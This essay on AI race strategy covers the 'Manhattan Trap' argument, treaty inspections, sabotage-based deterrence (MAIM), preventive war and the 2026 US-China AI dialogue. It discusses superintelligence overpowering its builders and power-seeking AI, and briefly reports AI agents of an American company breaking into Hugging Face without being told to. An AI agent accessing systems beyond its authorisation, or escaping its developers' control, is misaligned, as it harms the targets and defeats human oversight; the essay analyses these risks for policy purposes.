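In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Their title refers to the idea of an American Manhattan Project for AI. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that the same power would make the race more dangerous:

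- War becomes more likely, because a rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds.
- Loss of control becomes more dangerous, because a system that could overpower a great power could also overpower the people who built it. Racing leaves them less time to prevent this.
- A seizure of power at home becomes more likely, because whoever controls the system could use it against courts, voters and the army.

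The argument about war is the strongest of these. A government can't easily believe that its own superintelligence would leave China helpless and also expect Chinese leaders to do nothing while it builds one. The argument about loss of control leaves more room for disagreement, since a very powerful system might still be obedient, as believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine expect. But they need a reason to expect obedience from a system built in a hurry.

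Whether the trap makes racing a mistake depends on whether the extra danger outweighs the extra value of winning. If the rival is certain to win when the country holds back, the risk the country can accept rises from 16% to 67% as its confidence in the first three links rises from 50% to 90%. The added dangers would have to raise the chance of disaster by about 51 percentage points to offset that increase. If the rival has only a 20% chance of winning when the country holds back, the acceptable risk rises from 7% to 17%, so about ten extra points would offset it.

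The Manhattan Trap is much more persuasive to someone who doubts that the rival is racing. Someone who is sure of it can object that the rival's project would bring most of the same dangers anyway. The reply has to be that one side's restraint, or an agreement between the two, can change what the rival does.

### Cheating and inspections

A country that agreed to hold back would have to worry that its rival was continuing in secret. This is the main objection to an agreement among supporters of racing, and Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties rest on it. The worry is reasonable because, in the example above, holding back while the rival races is the worst outcome short of a disaster.

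Good inspections reduce both the temptation to cheat and the harm from being cheated. Suppose each country would catch a secret programme 80% of the time, early enough to restart its own and compete on equal terms. With an enmity of 0.67 and a 15% chance of disaster, the confidence each side needs falls from 74% to about 15%. If inspectors catch only half of all secret programmes, it falls to about 37%. An 80% detection rate would also turn the prisoner's dilemma at a 3% chance of disaster into a trust dilemma, because cheating would usually start a race that the cheat might lose.

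What counts as "early enough" depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If a short lead were decisive, inspectors would have far less time. The more extreme versions of the winner-take-all belief therefore make inspections both more valuable and harder to rely on.

Inspectors would probably look for large groups of chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that frontier AI may continue to require computing centres that are relatively easy to monitor, but more efficient algorithms could make smaller centres sufficient. Inspections might also reveal military or commercial secrets to a rival. Even reliable inspections only provide information, and somebody still has to punish a country that cheats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to deter a country that thinks it could dominate the world. They suggest severe economic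 sanctions as a starting point.

An agreement between two countries would also leave out everybody else. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Few of those projects are likely to have enough chips to compete today, but more would be able to if AI became cheaper to develop.

Some cooperation needs much less trust. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share techniques that keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think sharing safety research could similarly make every project safer and signal a wish to avoid a race. A careless rival is less dangerous with good safety techniques than without them, even if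 they make it feel freer to speed up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that doesn't trust treaties can threaten the rival's project instead of racing. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang had called on Trump to win "the AI War" in a newspaper advertisement less than two months earlier.

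Hendrycks and his co-authors call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would stop it, starting with covert sabotage. They could then use open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each country would know that the others could do this, so none would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage would be much cheaper than a race and more likely to keep a country safe.

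The proposal takes the winner-take-all belief seriously but reaches a different conclusion from Aschenbrenner's. If a rival's victory would be intolerable, a country can respond by preventing anyone from winning.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because the threat is obvious. A sabotaged training run may look like an ordinary software fault, and a government that doesn't know about the sabotage won't be deterred by it. An open attack makes the threat clear but is much more likely to start a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a secret cyberattack could also leave a country confident of winning a confrontation because it doesn't know that the other side has already compromised its systems.

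Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves more study but raise several problems:

- **Defences could improve.** A well-funded project could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, only missiles would be left.
- **Progress would continue elsewhere.** Attacks on large data centres don't stop people from inventing better algorithms or chips, so deterrence would probably buy time without halting AI permanently.
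- **Everyone has to understand the threat.** A government that doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous, or doesn't believe that its rivals think so, may cross a line that it didn't know existed.
- **A country could attack by mistake.** It might wrongly believe that its rival was training a forbidden system in a particular data centre.
- **The AI itself could become more dangerous.** Countries would want systems that are good at defeating a powerful human adversary, which might encourage the tendency to seek power that safety researchers fear.

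Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a commentary by three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, for further reasons to think MAIM is unstable. They don't reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear escalation and they can't tell whether racing or deterrence is more dangerous. A period of deterrence might also give governments time to reach an agreement, if the threats didn't make them too hostile to negotiate.

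### Preventive war

If sabotage failed, a government might consider a preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The enmity scale shows why the winner-take-all belief makes this tempting. Suppose a rival is certain to win safely unless somebody stops it. An attack has an even chance of ending its programme and leaving a world worth 0.95, but it may start a nuclear war as bad as a disaster. A government with an enmity of 0.67 would accept up to a 48% chance of that war, while one with an enmity of 0.16 would accept up to about 6%.

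The more frightened government could see an attack as worthwhile even when the attack was likely to fail. For a 10% chance of ending the rival's programme, it would accept about a 16% chance of nuclear war. Real leaders may not reason this coldly, but the calculation shows that the belief can justify starting a war as easily as neglecting safety.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers without concrete evidence may dismiss it as science fiction. A strike might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside. Rendall and colleagues draw the last point partly from a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash and partly from Wildeford and Delaney.

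A data centre training a dangerous system looks much like one serving a shopping website, so an attacker would struggle to justify a preventive war to its own people and allies. Scepticism about superintelligence makes such a war less likely, but it also makes governments less likely to guard against losing control of their own AI.

These reasons for doubt would weaken if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China and the United States could already go to war over the island, and a race for AI would give both another reason to fight.

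Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to dominate its rival. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has this weakness.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

While American officials were describing AI as a contest their country had to win, they were also talking to China about the technology's dangers. The two governments held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two sides announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

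*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their AI dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said it would be in November.

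The incident channel could help prevent a war from starting by mistake. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company, and nobody had told them to do so. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that the American government had ordered it. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent as a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to tell each other about.

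A warning would also have to be believable. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack would have good reason to call it an accident, so the channel would work best if the two sides could exchange technical evidence. Triolo thought the channel would need technical staff, and that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could currently support. He said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicated any talks on cooperation.

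Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, which he said was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

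The main result officials announced afterwards was an agreement on the military use of AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

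The understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A promise to keep a person involved could mean that an officer studies each decision carefully, or that he has ten seconds to approve whatever the computer recommends.

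Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. Three days before he met Xi, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

The announced measures don't limit how quickly either country develops AI or let either one inspect the other's data centres. An official in Washington who feared a secret Chinese programme before September would have known little more about it in December. The talks may still have made each side slightly more willing to believe that the other fears an accident, and in a trust dilemma a small increase in confidence can matter. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won could easily have had the opposite effect. Trump and Xi were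 due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
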